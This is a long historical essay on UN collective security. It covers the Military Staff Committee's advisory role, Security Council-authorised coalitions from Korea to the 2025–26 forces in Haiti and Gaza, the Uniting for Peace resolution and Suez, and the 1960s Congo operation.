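The governments were more cautious. At the World Summit of September 2005, they accepted two other deletions that the panel had proposed, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*. They agreed that the chapter on the Trusteeship Council, which had supervised territories on their way to self-government, should be deleted, and resolved to remove the references to the "enemy States" of the Second World War. But they only asked the Security Council to consider the Military Staff Committee's composition, mandate and working methods. Eight months later, *Council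 Responses to Tasks Established by the 2005 World Summit* (2006), from the think tank Security Council Report, found it unclear whether the Council would respond at all.

### Advice since 2010

The committee did become more active, as an adviser. Since 2010 the ten elected members of the Council have regularly attended by invitation. In 2012 the permanent members asked the committee to assess an African Union plan to enlarge its force in Somalia from 12,000 to 17,731 troops. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Assessments prepared by the MSC on specific peacekeeping operations* that the committee judged the plan feasible but warned that the force might then face a long fight against insurgents. Five days later the Council authorised the increase. It may well have done so without the committee's advice, but its resolution took up several of the committee's points.

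Two years later the committee reviewed the deployment of a UN force in the Central African Republic. It criticised UN planning as inflexible and the search for troops as too slow, and recommended that the UN Secretariat plan in advance for likely crises and hold a yearly conference to find contributors.

The committee's officers also began to visit peacekeeping missions. On the second trip, to Côte d'Ivoire in April 2015, they found that the UN's peacekeeping department expected the coming elections to bring more danger in the west of the country, while the mission's military leaders expected it in Abidjan, the largest city. The committee sided with the military leaders (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Military Staff Committee missions to the field*). Such a second opinion could help the Council, but the committee did not normally report to it directly. Instead, each officer took any agreed conclusions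 to their own ambassador.

A mid-2024 article in Just Security describes further changes. The committee met 33 times in 2023 and discussed 39 topics. Until February 2024, the permanent members opened and closed each meeting alone, and the elected members joined only in between. The elected members can now stay throughout, but they still attend as guests because full membership would require a Charter amendment. In February the committee also wrote to the Council's president, advising the UN to prepare for the possible rapid withdrawal of its eleven peacekeeping operations. In April two officers from the African Union's equivalent committee joined a visit to the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The UN Military Staff Committee sent the Council a report on the year's activities with its *Letter dated 17 December 2024 from the Chair of the United Nations* (2024).

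The need for unanimity still causes the committee trouble, even over field visits. It made none between 2018 and 2021, at first mainly because visa problems with host countries complicated Russia's participation, and later because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The visits then resumed without Russia. Every Council member must agree before the committee can publish a report on a visit. Russia withheld its agreement because it had not taken part, so the committee had formally released no reports since 2018. Committee members apparently told Just Security that they expected resistance to any attempt to restore the committee's Charter role, and preferred to proceed in small steps.

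## Security Council permission for national coalitions

The Security Council had permitted a coalition similar to the Gulf War one to fight in Korea in 1950, two years after the Article 43 talks stopped. It still turns to coalitions for operations that need more force than peacekeepers have. In *The Crisis in Peacekeeping*, the Oxford scholar Adam Roberts (1994) lists them among the parts of the international security system that differ from what the Charter laid down.

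The Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Council acts. When the Council authorises force, certain states may lawfully fight for a purpose it has stated. The Council neither commands their troops nor obliges any government to take part, and the states that fight normally pay their own costs. The resolutions usually permit "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", which diplomats understand to include war. No article of the Charter describes this arrangement, although the International Court of Justice accepted in 1962 that the Council could act without special agreements.

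Control over such an operation consists of five powers: deciding when it starts, setting its aim, commanding the troops, demanding reports and deciding when it ends. The Council sets the aim, at least formally, because it adopts the resolution. In Korea, Kuwait and Libya, it gave up most of the other four powers.

| Power | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990–91 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Each state; the United States had already ordered in its air force and navy | The coalition, at any time after 15 January 1991 | The participating states, at once |
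| Aim | Repel the attack and restore peace and security in the area | Get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area | Protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone, without an occupation force |
| Command | A general whom the United States chose | Left open; in practice, mainly the United States | Left open; NATO took over within two weeks |
| Reporting | American reports "as appropriate" | Participants keep the Council "regularly informed" | Participants inform the Secretary-General, who reports to the Council |
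| End | No date | No date | No date; the Council ended the permission after seven months |

### Korea and the American command

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Security Council called for a ceasefire the same day. On 27 June, after UN observers reported that the North Koreans had neither stopped nor withdrawn, the Council recommended that member states give the South whatever help it needed to repel the attack.

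The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but its representative had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to Taiwan, still held China's seat. Seven members voted in favour, the minimum the Charter then required, according to the record printed with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 84* (1950). Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part.

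The Soviet Union later argued that the Korean resolutions were void because Article 27 requires the concurring votes of the permanent members and it had not voted. The other governments treated its absence as an abstention, which they had already stopped counting as a veto. The Soviet Union did not repeat the boycott.

The Council only recommended help, so no member had a duty to send troops. Its recommendation also had a modest legal effect, because Article 51 already allows states to help a victim of attack defend itself. The resolution mattered more politically, because it presented the war as a defence of the Charter. Fifteen other countries eventually sent combat units to fight beside the Americans and South Koreans, who supplied most of the troops.

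On 7 July, the Council recommended that contributors place their forces under a unified command led by the United States, and asked Washington to name the commander. The command could fly the UN flag alongside the national ones at its own discretion, which made the force look like a UN army, but no UN body directed it. President Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, who took his orders from Washington. When Truman dismissed him nine months later, he did not need anyone's approval at the UN.

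The aim was also open to broad interpretation. By the end of September MacArthur's forces had repelled the attack and driven the North Koreans back across the border, but restoring "international peace and security in the area" could mean much more than that. In October his forces advanced into North Korea, with encouragement from the General Assembly, and China then entered the war.

### Kuwait and Libya

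The Council acted over Kuwait with all its permanent members present. On 29 November 1990 it adopted resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining (UN Security Council voting record, *Security Council resolution 678*, 1990). Roberts notes that no permanent member cast a veto between the end of May 1990 and May 1993.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. If it stayed, states "co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" could use all necessary means to remove it. The Council set the earliest date for an attack but left those states to decide whether and when to attack. It named no leading state or commander, and nobody fought under the UN flag. The coalition began bombing on 17 January, and President Bush halted the offensive on 28 February, after Iraqi forces had left Kuwait.

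The resolution on Libya was more specific. In March 2011 the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had promised to show its defenders no mercy. On 17 March the Council authorised states, acting alone or through regional organisations, to protect civilians by all necessary measures and to enforce a ban on flights, but it ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. French aircraft attacked two days later, and NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month.

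Russia and China soon complained that NATO was helping the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, which the Council had not authorised. NATO replied that attacking his forces protected civilians, because those forces were a threat for as long as they could fight. The resolution's wording allowed this reading, though it's hard to believe that all the abstaining governments expected the campaign to last until the regime fell. In practice, the states supplying the aircraft decided what the Council's mandate meant.

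### The reverse veto

Russia could not stop the Libyan operation once it had let the resolution pass. The permission had no end date, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto a decision to end it. Lawyers call this the reverse veto, because a veto normally keeps the Council from acting but here keeps in force a permission the Council has already given.

If the Council permits a coalition to act with no end date, a permanent member can keep the permission in force by vetoing any resolution to end it. The United States could do this for a coalition it leads, even if the other fourteen members wanted the coalition to stop. If the permission lasts only one year, the Council must vote to renew it, and a Russian veto would let it lapse even if the other fourteen members wanted it to continue.

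The Korean command is an extreme case. When the Soviet representative returned to the Council in August 1950, he could veto new resolutions but not undo the old ones. The command outlasted the 1953 armistice and still exists. In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali told North Korea that only the United States could dissolve it, because the Council had recommended creating the command but hadn't made it a UN body.

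In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, arguing that Iraq's breaches of its 1991 ceasefire terms had revived the permission given by Resolution 678 in 1990. France and Russia rejected the argument, as did most international lawyers. But the Council could not settle the matter by cancelling the permission, because the United States or Britain could have vetoed the cancellation. The Council did vote unanimously to end its permission to use force in Libya from 31 October 2011, but by then Gaddafi was dead and NATO was ready to leave.

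Open-ended permissions can reasonably be defended, because governments will hesitate to land troops if a rival can withdraw the operation's legal basis during the fighting. Since the 1990s the Council has therefore often used fixed terms, which protect a coalition for a known period and then require fresh consent. A resolution could also allow any nine members to end the permission, with no veto. A leading state would have to accept that rule in advance, and the Council did not include it for Korea, Kuwait or Libya, or for the forces it authorised in Haiti and Gaza in 2025.

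### The Gang Suppression Force in Haiti

Armed gangs control most of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. In October 2023 the Council authorised a Kenyan-led mission to support the Haitian police. The mission was supposed to have 2,500 personnel, but it lacked money and had fewer than 1,000 by September 2025, according to the Associated Press report *UN authorises much larger force to fight gangs in Haiti* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

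On 30 September 2025 the Council let member states turn this mission into a Gang Suppression Force. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793* (2025) allows the force up to 5,500 soldiers and police officers and 50 civilians. The force may attack gangs without the Haitian police and, in exceptional circumstances, arrest and detain people. A Standing Group of Partners gives it strategic direction and selects its commander. The group's members are the Bahamas, Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya and the United States.

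Voluntary contributions pay for the force's personnel, while a UN office provides food, fuel, medical care, transport and bases, and reimburses countries for their equipment, including weapons. This was meant to fix the problems of the Kenyan-led mission, whose weakness the American representative blamed on a lack of "true burden-sharing". The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025) records the reply of China's delegate, who said that a certain country had forgotten its own promise to fund that mission and owed the UN $800 million for peacekeeping. Russia objected to the unrestricted mandate and doubted that the force would find enough personnel. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and the other twelve members voted in favour.

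Russia's doubt about personnel has proved right so far. In October 2026 the force's special representative told the Council that it had 2,000 troops, just over a third of its target, according to Arab News' *Four Salvadoran air force members missing after gang ambush in Haiti*. He said it was making a difference with what it had. That month gangs set fire to one of its armoured vehicles, and four Salvadoran airmen went missing. In late November the police and the force reported a wider offensive, but The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found that nearly all the reported results came from the police and the force themselves.

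The permission originally lasted twelve months. In September 2026 the Council extended it only to 31 March 2027, with the same three countries abstaining, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) reports. China or Russia could have ended it then and will have another chance in March. Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU prorrogó seis meses la misión* (2026) adds that the Council asked for progress reports every six months. The 2025 resolution had provided for quarterly reports.

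Haiti's government also has help from outside the authorised force, since a government can invite foreign troops onto its territory without the Council's permission. In November 2026, after reports that El Salvador had sent more than 2,000 soldiers, the UN said that the great majority were not part of the force. Canal 12's *Haití promete restablecer el orden con apoyo de El Salvador* explains that these soldiers therefore fall outside the remit of the UN support office, which includes checks on human rights. If the reports are accurate, Haiti may have nearly as many foreign soldiers outside the authorised force as in it.

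### The International Stabilization Force in Gaza

The Council gave up more control in the case of Gaza. In October 2025 a ceasefire took effect between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed the territory. On 17 November the Council endorsed the American plan behind the ceasefire and authorised a temporary International Stabilization Force. China and Russia again abstained.

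Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), the force is to help secure Gaza's borders, ensure its demilitarisation, protect civilians and aid operations, and train Palestinian police. It may use all necessary measures. A new body called the Board of Peace, chaired by President Trump, gives the force strategic guidance, and the force's command must be acceptable to the board. Voluntary contributions fund the force, and the board sends the Council a written report every six months. The permission expires on 31 December 2027, but the United States could veto any attempt to end it earlier. Any renewal is to be in full cooperation with Egypt and Israel.

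The resolution sets no target for troop numbers. At the vote, the American representative expected countries such as Indonesia and Azerbaijan to contribute, according to the Council's verbatim record, *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2025). By December 2026 Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had signed agreements to contribute, but no contingent had entered Gaza. The force had a commander, the American general Jasper Jeffers, and a headquarters team of up to 50 American officers and more than 15 from five other countries, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. On 3 December Jeffers said the force could receive up to 500 troops within sixty days. Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes over issues including Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal.

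Israel has no seat on the Council, but its army controls the ground where the force will arrive, so in practice the operation could not start without its consent. The Israeli cabinet gave that consent only on 29 November 2026, for a pilot deployment whose sole mission would be to disarm Hamas. Daily Sabah's *Trump-backed peacekeeping force to deploy up to 500 personnel in Gaza* points out that this mission is narrower than the Council's mandate. Jeffers described the first tasks as securing roads, bases and other sites, so the troops would begin with neither disarmament nor the protection of civilians.

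### Arguments for and against coalitions

Supporters say authorised coalitions deploy faster than UN forces. Their best example is Somalia in 1992. The UN deployment there was late and, according to Scheffer, should have been complete by October. The Council authorised the American-led coalition on 3 December, and marines landed six days later. Coalitions can also fight on a scale the UN could not organise. The United States alone sent more than half a million troops to the Gulf, with the ships, aircraft and staff to keep them there.

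But in Haiti and Gaza the Council used the same legal method, and after a year one force had about a third of its personnel and the other had no contingents in place. The force in Somalia most likely deployed quickly because the United States sent its own soldiers. In Haiti the United States helps direct a force that relies on countries such as Chad, Guatemala and El Salvador, and in Gaza it commands a force but says that no American troops will enter the territory. The comparison is imperfect because it is harder to recruit troops to fight gangs or disarm Hamas than to guard food deliveries, and because Israel's consent came late. Still, the Council's permission doesn't supply troops, so someone has to recruit them country by country.

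The argument about command has the same weakness. In Korea and Kuwait, one government supplied most of the foreign troops and its general gave the orders, so allies who disagreed could do little to obstruct them. The Haitian force has a commander and a special representative, with seven governments above them. This may work well enough, but it is still command by committee, though the committee is smaller and friendlier than the Military Staff Committee.

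Critics object that coalitions form only where a capable state has an interest. The United States cared about Kuwait partly because of oil, and it has reasons to worry about disorder in Haiti. In Rwanda, by contrast, the Council authorised a French-led operation only in late June 1994, eleven weeks after the genocide began. Defenders of coalitions can reply that a standing UN force would not remove this bias, because the Council would still have to vote to send it and any permanent member could veto it. That is true, but governments could then agree to intervene without risking their own soldiers.

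The other objection is that the Council authorizes wars it does not control. Setting end dates for its authorizations gives it some control. Requiring reports helps less, because the people running an operation write them and the Council has few ways to check them. The Council could insist on tighter terms, but a government supplying the troops can refuse them and stay home, or act without permission, as NATO members did over Kosovo in 1999 after Russia made clear that it would veto a resolution.

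Loose terms also help explain why the permanent members can agree on coalitions when they could not agree on Article 43. A permanent member can let a coalition go ahead simply by not vetoing it, without sending or promising any troops. China and Russia did not veto the operations in Libya, Haiti and Gaza, though they criticised all three.

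## The Uniting for Peace resolution and the invention of peacekeeping

When a permanent member uses its veto, the Security Council cannot authorise a coalition. The United States faced this problem in August 1950, when the Soviet representative ended his boycott and could block any further resolution on Korea. No state had a veto in the General Assembly, where the United States could count on a large majority. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted resolution 377 A, known as Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

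The resolution set up a procedure for bypassing a deadlocked Council and asked members to keep troops ready for the UN. The request achieved little, but the procedure led in 1956 to the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which was very different from anything the Assembly had planned in 1950.

### What the Assembly claimed

Under the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly takes up a case at once if disagreement among the Security Council's permanent members has kept the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures to members, including armed force if there is a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not if there is only a threat.

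If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within twenty-four hours of a request by a majority of UN members or any seven members of the Security Council. *Uniting for Peace* (2014) notes that the number is nine in today's larger Council. No permanent member can veto the request, because calling a session counts as a procedural matter.

Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, called the scheme a violation of the Charter, which in his view reserved enforcement to the Council. He argued that requiring unanimity among the five powers protected everyone from a reckless decision that might start a world war, whereas anyone with enough influence could put together a majority in the Assembly. Supporters replied that the Charter gives the Council only "primary" responsibility for peace, so the Assembly has some responsibility too.

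The legal objection is weaker than it sounds because, as the Swedish delegate pointed out in the January 1952 debate, the Assembly can only make recommendations. Vyshinsky's political worry was more serious. Sweden partly shared it, since its government would not promise in advance to join measures that only a majority of the great powers supported. The Soviet Union later used the procedure itself. In June 1967, after the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, it became the first state to have a session called through the Assembly's members instead of the Council, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace*.

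### The request for troops

An early American draft, published by the US State Department, would have asked each member to "designate" one or more UN units until Article 43 forces existed. The version the Assembly adopted only recommended that members maintain suitable units within their armed forces. A government could supply them "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which usually meant asking its parliament, and could use them for its own defence in the meantime.

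In April 1951 the UN wrote to all members to ask what they had done. The United Nations' *Uniting for Peace* (1951) contains the first replies. Canada had recruited a special force for Korea, but said sending it elsewhere would require Parliament's approval. France pointed to its war in Indochina and its obligations to NATO. Britain listed its warships off Korea and its commitments in Malaya and elsewhere, and said its forces in those areas would be available to the UN if aggression occurred there. Pakistan could spare nothing while its dispute with India over Kashmir continued. Guatemala said it could not afford to contribute. Honduras planned to train an infantry battalion, but would use it only against subversion at home.

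India refused both on principle and for lack of money. Its government thought a UN force would emphasise the organisation's power to compel over its role as a mediator, and said it would take no steps.

Washington did not press its allies very hard to name units. In *Circular telegram*, Secretary of State Acheson (1951) told American diplomats that a government's reply should be affirmative in tone even if it could not identify any troops. He added that offering NATO forces in support of UN action did not imply a definite obligation to use them.

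The UN General Assembly's *Methods which might be used to maintain and strengthen international peace* (1952) records the count of replies that Vyshinsky gave in January 1952. By his count, 38 of the 60 members had answered. Eighteen had agreed to earmark forces, nine had refused, seven had been evasive and four had merely acknowledged the letter. Vyshinsky was hostile to the plan, and he decided which answers were evasive. But even eighteen may be too high, because he complained that some of the positive replies, including Australia's, avoided the question. The Australian delegate had just told the same committee that no further action was required of his country at present. The American delegate found the responses encouraging on the whole, according to the UN General Assembly record of the previous day.

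That month's debate weakened the request further. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1951, reports that the Assembly's political committee voted 33 to 7, with 18 abstentions, for a Guatemalan amendment that let each state judge how far it was able to maintain units for the UN. Egypt and six other states also secured a clause saying that nothing in the new resolution permitted measures in any country without its consent. The committee that oversaw the scheme soon stopped work. In December 1953 the British minister Selwyn Lloyd said, in Hansard's *Collective Measures Committee*, that it had not met since March.

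In the Article 43 talks, Soviet opposition had made it hard to tell how many troops the other governments would have committed. The Soviet Union could not block the 1951 request, yet the response was still poor. This supports the view that states are reluctant to promise troops for unknown wars, but it is not conclusive, because several governments were fighting in Korea or in their colonies and rearming against the Soviet Union, and so had few soldiers to spare.

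### Suez and the first force

In July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose main shareholders were the British government and French investors. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October. Britain and France, posing as neutral, then demanded that both sides withdraw from the canal, and began bombing Egyptian airfields on 31 October.

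On 30 October Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution calling on Israel to withdraw, and then a similar Soviet one. The next day Yugoslavia proposed an emergency session of the Assembly. Seven Council members voted in favour, exactly the number required. Britain and France voted against, but could not veto the proposal. Britain had co-sponsored Uniting for Peace in 1950 with Soviet vetoes in mind.

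The Assembly met on 1 November and early the next morning called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, abstained because the resolution did nothing to keep the peace afterwards. He proposed an international force to keep the peace while governments worked on a political settlement. He had at first considered giving the British and French troops a UN role, but few governments would have accepted invaders as peacekeepers.

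On 4 November the Assembly asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld for a plan within forty-eight hours. The vote was 57 to none, and Egypt, Israel, Britain and France were among the 19 states that abstained. Hammarskjöld had doubted that the idea would work, but he sent a first report the same day. On 5 November the Assembly created a UN command under General E. L. M. Burns, a Canadian who already led the UN's truce observers in the region. British and French paratroopers landed in Egypt that day. Hammarskjöld's second report, on 6 November, set out how the force would work, and the Assembly approved it on the 7th, hours after the ceasefire took effect.

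The first soldiers of the United Nations Emergency Force reached Egypt on 15 November, eleven days after the Assembly had asked for a plan. Some wore uniforms that looked British, so the UN had American helmet liners sprayed blue to tell them apart from British troops. By February 1957 the force had about 6,000 troops from ten countries: Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Denmark, Finland, India, Indonesia, Norway, Sweden and Yugoslavia. In 1947 Ridgway had proposed roughly ten times that number for the American army's contribution alone. India had declined to earmark any troops in 1951, but it could now see exactly what they would do, and it sent one of the larger contingents.

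The British and French left in December 1956, and the Israelis by March 1957. They left mainly because of American pressure, not because the UN force drove them out. Above all, the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to go. But Britain and France had claimed to be separating the combatants, and once the UN offered to do that, they could leave without admitting that the claim was false.

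### Rules for a force that fights nobody

The UN had sent military observers to Palestine and Kashmir in 1948 but had never deployed whole units between armies. Brian Urquhart, the UN official who did much to turn the improvised force into a regular practice, described its soldiers as "the catalyst for peace rather than as the instruments of war" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Roberts identifies three linked principles behind the operations that followed: the parties consent, the peacekeepers are impartial, and they avoid force in most circumstances.

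The requirement for Egypt's consent addressed its fear of another occupation. The last British garrison had left the canal zone only in June 1956, and Nasser did not want foreign troops there again under a different flag. The Assembly had no power to impose them on him. He also had some influence over which troops came. He objected to a Canadian infantry battalion, the Queen's Own Rifles, because its name and uniform seemed too British, so Canada sent signallers, transport and supply troops instead. Israel refused to admit the force at all, so it stayed on the Egyptian side of the armistice line.

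Britain and France had wanted international control of the Suez Canal, and Egypt worried that a UN force might impose it. Hammarskjöld therefore told the Assembly that the force should be impartial and should not influence the military balance in the conflict, and thereby the political balance. Its job was to supervise the ceasefire and the withdrawal, and then to watch the border.

The soldiers could fire in self-defence but could not start a fight. This reassured Egypt and the contributing governments, which had not sent their men to join a war. Roberts quotes Marrack Goulding, a later head of UN peacekeeping, as saying that under this rule peacekeepers were armed on the assumption that the parties would keep their promises. From 1973 the UN's definition of self-defence included resisting armed people who blocked a mission's work, but commanders rarely used this wider permission. A convoy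 escort that shot its way through a roadblock would still need the same militia's cooperation the next day.

Excluding the permanent members from the force kept both the Soviet Union and the United States from using it to gain a foothold. On 5 November the Soviet Union had proposed that the two countries intervene together to stop the attack on Egypt, and President Eisenhower had refused. The rule also reversed the plan for Article 43, under which the permanent members would have supplied most of the forces. Roberts notes that, as a result, UN forces sometimes lacked the authority and strength of a great power. The UN later made exceptions, admitting British troops to its force in Cyprus in 1964 and French troops to the one in Lebanon in 1978.

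The command arrangements also differed from those in Korea. General Burns answered to the Secretary-General and no government appointed him, although each contingent stayed under its own country's discipline. States had argued over command at Dumbarton Oaks and in the Military Staff Committee, but they gave it up more readily for a small force that would not attack anyone.

### Egypt asks the force to leave

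For ten years the border was fairly quiet. The force also had a post at Sharm el-Sheikh, overlooking the strait that ships use to reach Israel's southern port of Eilat. Israel had withdrawn from there in 1957, expecting the strait to stay open.

On the night of 16 May 1967, with Egyptian troops moving into Sinai, an Egyptian officer asked the UN commander to pull his men back from the border. Secretary-General U Thant replied that the force could not stand aside to let two armies meet, and that he would treat a request to do so as a request for complete withdrawal. On 18 May Egypt's foreign minister formally requested complete withdrawal, and U Thant agreed the same day. Nasser announced the closure of the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships on the night of 22 May. Some peacekeepers were still waiting to go home when Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June, and fifteen of them died in the fighting.

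U Thant's critics said he gave in too quickly. They cited a private 1957 memorandum in which Hammarskjöld wrote that Egypt had limited its own freedom to expel the force before its task was complete. They argued that U Thant could therefore have disputed Egypt's request, or at least taken it to the Assembly. He answered that the memorandum was not an agreement with Egypt and that consent had always been the basis of the force.

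The legal question was arguable, but U Thant had little practical choice. The force had shrunk to about 3,400 lightly armed soldiers among a large Egyptian army, which had already begun to take over its posts. India and Yugoslavia, two of the main contributors, told him they would withdraw their troops whatever he decided. When he suggested moving the force to the Israeli side of the border, Israel refused. Delay might have allowed a few more days for diplomacy, which could have mattered, but the force still could not have stayed against Egypt's will.

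### The 1958 study and the case against a standing force

Hammarskjöld had reviewed the experience long before this, in a study he gave the Assembly in October 1958. He wanted future forces to follow similar rules. They should enter a country only with its consent, not become parties to internal conflicts, and exclude troops from the permanent members and from any other country with a special interest in the dispute.

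He advised the Assembly to do no more than endorse such principles, because nobody could know what form the next operation would need to take. In Lebanon that year, the UN had used unarmed observers, many of them officers, to investigate reports of men and weapons crossing the border. Infantry battalions like those in Sinai would have been of little use for that. The trouble over the Queen's Own Rifles also suggests that a standing force with a fixed membership would probably include some nationality that the next host would reject.

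This is a good argument against keeping one ready-made force for every crisis, but a weaker one against keeping a varied pool of troops from which the UN could choose. It also applies only to operations that need the host's consent. A force meant to resist an invader would not need the invader's agreement on which troops to include. But Hammarskjöld was writing about the forces that states had shown they would accept, which were small, temporary and borrowed, and could stay only while the host government wanted them.

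The limits of such a force were clear the week it was created. On 4 November 1956 Soviet troops entered Budapest to crush an uprising, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution against the intervention. The Council called a second emergency session by the same procedure, this time by ten votes to one. The Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw and asked to send observers. The Soviet Union refused both, and no government proposed to send troops in by force. Peacekeepers had given Britain and France the way out of Egypt they were looking for, but the Soviet Union intended to stay in Hungary and kept troops there until 1991.

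## The Congo operation of 1960 to 1964 and the reaction against it

Less than two years after his 1958 study, Hammarskjöld told the Security Council that a UN force in the Congo would follow the study's rules, which included firing only in self-defence and staying out of internal conflicts. By January 1963 the force had attacked airfields from the air and defeated a breakaway province. The Congo shows what happened when a Secretary-General ran a large military operation with vague instructions, though it did not test a standing force, because governments still lent the soldiers.

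### From assistance to the use of force

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within days, and Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's agreement. Moise Tshombe then declared the mineral-rich province of Katanga independent, with Belgian support. President Joseph Kasa-Vubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba asked the UN for military help. According to *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*, a chapter of the UN yearbook for 1960, more than 11,000 UN troops had arrived by the end of July.

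Lumumba expected the UN troops to end Katanga's secession. Hammarskjöld cancelled their first move into the province, planned for 6 August, because his envoy Ralph Bunche reported that they would probably meet armed opposition. The Security Council then declared the troops' entry necessary but repeated that they must not influence any internal conflict. They entered peacefully that month and left Tshombe, the secessionist leader, in power. Lumumba, who thought the Council had put the force at his government's disposal, accepted Soviet aircraft and sent his own army against the secessionists.

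The Council passed five main resolutions on the force:

| Date | What the Council decided | Permission to use force | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1960 | Give the Congolese government military assistance; Belgium to withdraw | Not mentioned | 8–0; China, France and Britain abstained |
| 22 July 1960 | Secretary-General to take all necessary action to bring about the Belgian withdrawal | Not mentioned | Unanimous |
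| 9 August 1960 | UN troops to enter Katanga, without taking sides | Not mentioned | 9–0; France and Italy abstained |
| 21 February 1961 | Prevent civil war; foreign officers, advisers and mercenaries to leave | As a last resort, to prevent civil war | 9–0; France and the Soviet Union abstained |
| 24 November 1961 | Condemn the secession; remove the foreigners | To arrest, detain or deport them | 9–0; France and Britain abstained |

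In February, the UN Security Council (1961) included the words "the use of force, if necessary, in the last resort" only in the clause on civil war. The United States, Britain and three other members said they understood this as permission to stop clashes between Congolese troops, not to impose a political settlement. In November, *Security Council resolution 169 (1961)* went further by allowing "the requisite measure of force" against foreign personnel.

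Neither resolution expressly authorised a war to end the secession, but if the UN removed the foreigners from Katanga's army, the secession would probably collapse. A UN military mission counted 510 foreign officers and non-commissioned officers in that army in June 1961, and only 142 Congolese ones.

### Fighting in Katanga

The first serious fighting came between the two resolutions of 1961. In August the central government ordered the foreign officers out and asked the UN to help. *Questions Concerning the Situation in the Congo (Leopoldville)*, the UN yearbook's account of 1961, treats this request as the legal authority for what followed. On 28 August UN troops began rounding up the officers but stopped when the Belgian consul promised to send them home. By 9 September, 273 had left and 65 were waiting to go, but at least 104 had failed to report.

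UN troops resumed their operation on 13 September, and this time the Katangese fought back. The UN had no warplanes, so a single jet flown by a foreign pilot stopped it from sending reinforcements. Katangese forces surrounded an Irish company at the town of Jadotville and captured it. Hammarskjöld, who had just arrived in the Congo, agreed to meet Tshombe at Ndola in Northern Rhodesia. His aircraft crashed near there on the night of 17 September, and all sixteen people aboard died. Mohamed Chande Othman, a Tanzanian judge who reviewed the evidence for the UN, concluded in 2017 that an external attack was a plausible cause, but nobody has established what happened.

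A ceasefire followed on 20 September. The UN then obtained military aircraft from Ethiopia, India and Sweden, and fought Katangese forces again in December. Tshombe promised to end the secession but delayed for another year. On 28 December 1962, after Katangese forces had fired on its positions for several days, the UN force began an offensive across the province. Swedish jets destroyed most of Katanga's aircraft on the ground. Tshombe gave up the secession in mid-January, and UN troops entered his last stronghold, Kolwezi, on 21 January.

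Dorn (2013), a Canadian scholar of peacekeeping, notes that the UN emphasised self-defence and its soldiers' freedom of movement in justifying this use of force. These arguments let the UN advance through Katanga without claiming a right to conquer it, because soldiers who may go anywhere and shoot at anyone who stops them don't need separate permission to defeat an army that blocks the roads.

According to United Nations figures, the Congo operation reached a peak strength of 19,828 in July 1961, suffered 250 deaths and cost $400.1 million. The force in Egypt had been less than a third as large.

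### Who gave the orders

The Secretary-General gave instructions to a civilian representative in Leopoldville, the capital, who worked with the force commander. Another civilian represented the UN in Katanga. *United Nations Peacekeeping in the Congo* (Lefever and Joshua, 1966), a study for an American government agency, distinguishes the Security Council's control of the Secretary-General from his control of his officials and the commander's control of the troops.

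The Council's control was weak because its members disagreed about what they had told Hammarskjöld to do. In August 1960 he argued that his reading of the resolutions stood unless the Council adopted another, which would have required his critics to win seven of the eleven votes and avoid a veto. The Soviet Union and Poland replied that his reading had no legal force until the Council approved it. He would then have needed the seven votes himself, and the Soviet Union could have blocked him with its veto.

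Hammarskjöld's rule prevailed, and deadlock in the Security Council then gave him more discretion. The Soviet Union vetoed drafts supporting his approach in September and December 1960, while its own drafts won too few votes to pass. He had not sought quite so much freedom. He set up an advisory committee of states, most of which supplied troops, and in December suggested that representatives of the Council and the Assembly share responsibility for interpreting the mandate.

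Hammarskjöld's control over his own officials was also incomplete. On 5 September 1960 Kasa-Vubu and Lumumba each declared the other dismissed. That night the UN closed the main airports to all traffic but its own, and the next day it shut the capital's radio station. Andrew Cordier, the American official temporarily in charge, made these decisions on the spot, and Hammarskjöld accepted responsibility for them. The closures applied to both sides but hurt Lumumba more, because he needed aircraft to bring in loyal troops, while Kasa-Vubu could broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river.

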